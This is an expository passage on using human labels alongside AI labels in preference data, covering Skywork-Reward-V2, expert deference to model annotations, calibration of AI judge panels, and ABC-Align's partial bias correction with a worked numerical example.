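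*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human labels to guide the automatic selection of a much larger dataset. Fewer than 20 trained raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 of the selected pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A small, carefully selected dataset can therefore be enough to outperform a larger model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human labels.

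People who review AI labels may also defer to them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a model's annotations of 25 records of AI research. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. The model's labels may be very good, or the experts may have accepted plausible labels when they would have chosen different ones on their own. Having experts label some records before seeing the model's labels would show how often this happens.

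Human labels can also be used to correct AI judges' outputs. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined many AI judges and adjusted their joint probabilities to match a small labelled sample. On RewardBench, the full panel reached an average loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300, so even weak judges evidently added information. But a loss that low is possible only when the answers are clear. If 84% of people choose the more popular answer in every pair, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.44 on individual labels.

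Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, correct AI labels during training. The AI judge labels a large set of pairs, including a few that people have also labelled. On those few, the difference between the human and AI labels gives an estimate of the AI's bias. Earlier methods subtract the whole estimate, which removes the bias on average. With few human labels, however, the estimate is itself unreliable, and more AI labels can't fix that. ABC-Align subtracts only a share of it, ideally:

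a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in human labels that the AI's labels don't predict. The method applies the formula to training steps, but a single percentage is a simpler example. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the AI judge does so in 70%. B is 0.1, and S might be 0.2. With 20 human labels, a is 0.5. The AI labels alone are off by 10 points, and the typical error after a full correction is also 10 points. Applying half the correction reduces the error to about 7 points. With 200 human labels, a rises to 0.91 because the estimate of the bias is much more reliable.

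A developer doesn't know B in advance, so the method adjusts the correction during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it works better than earlier methods for reward models and for two ways of training language models directly, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. The correction treats human labels as the standard, so if people choose the longer answer 60% of the time for a bad reason, the corrected labels will favour it just as often.
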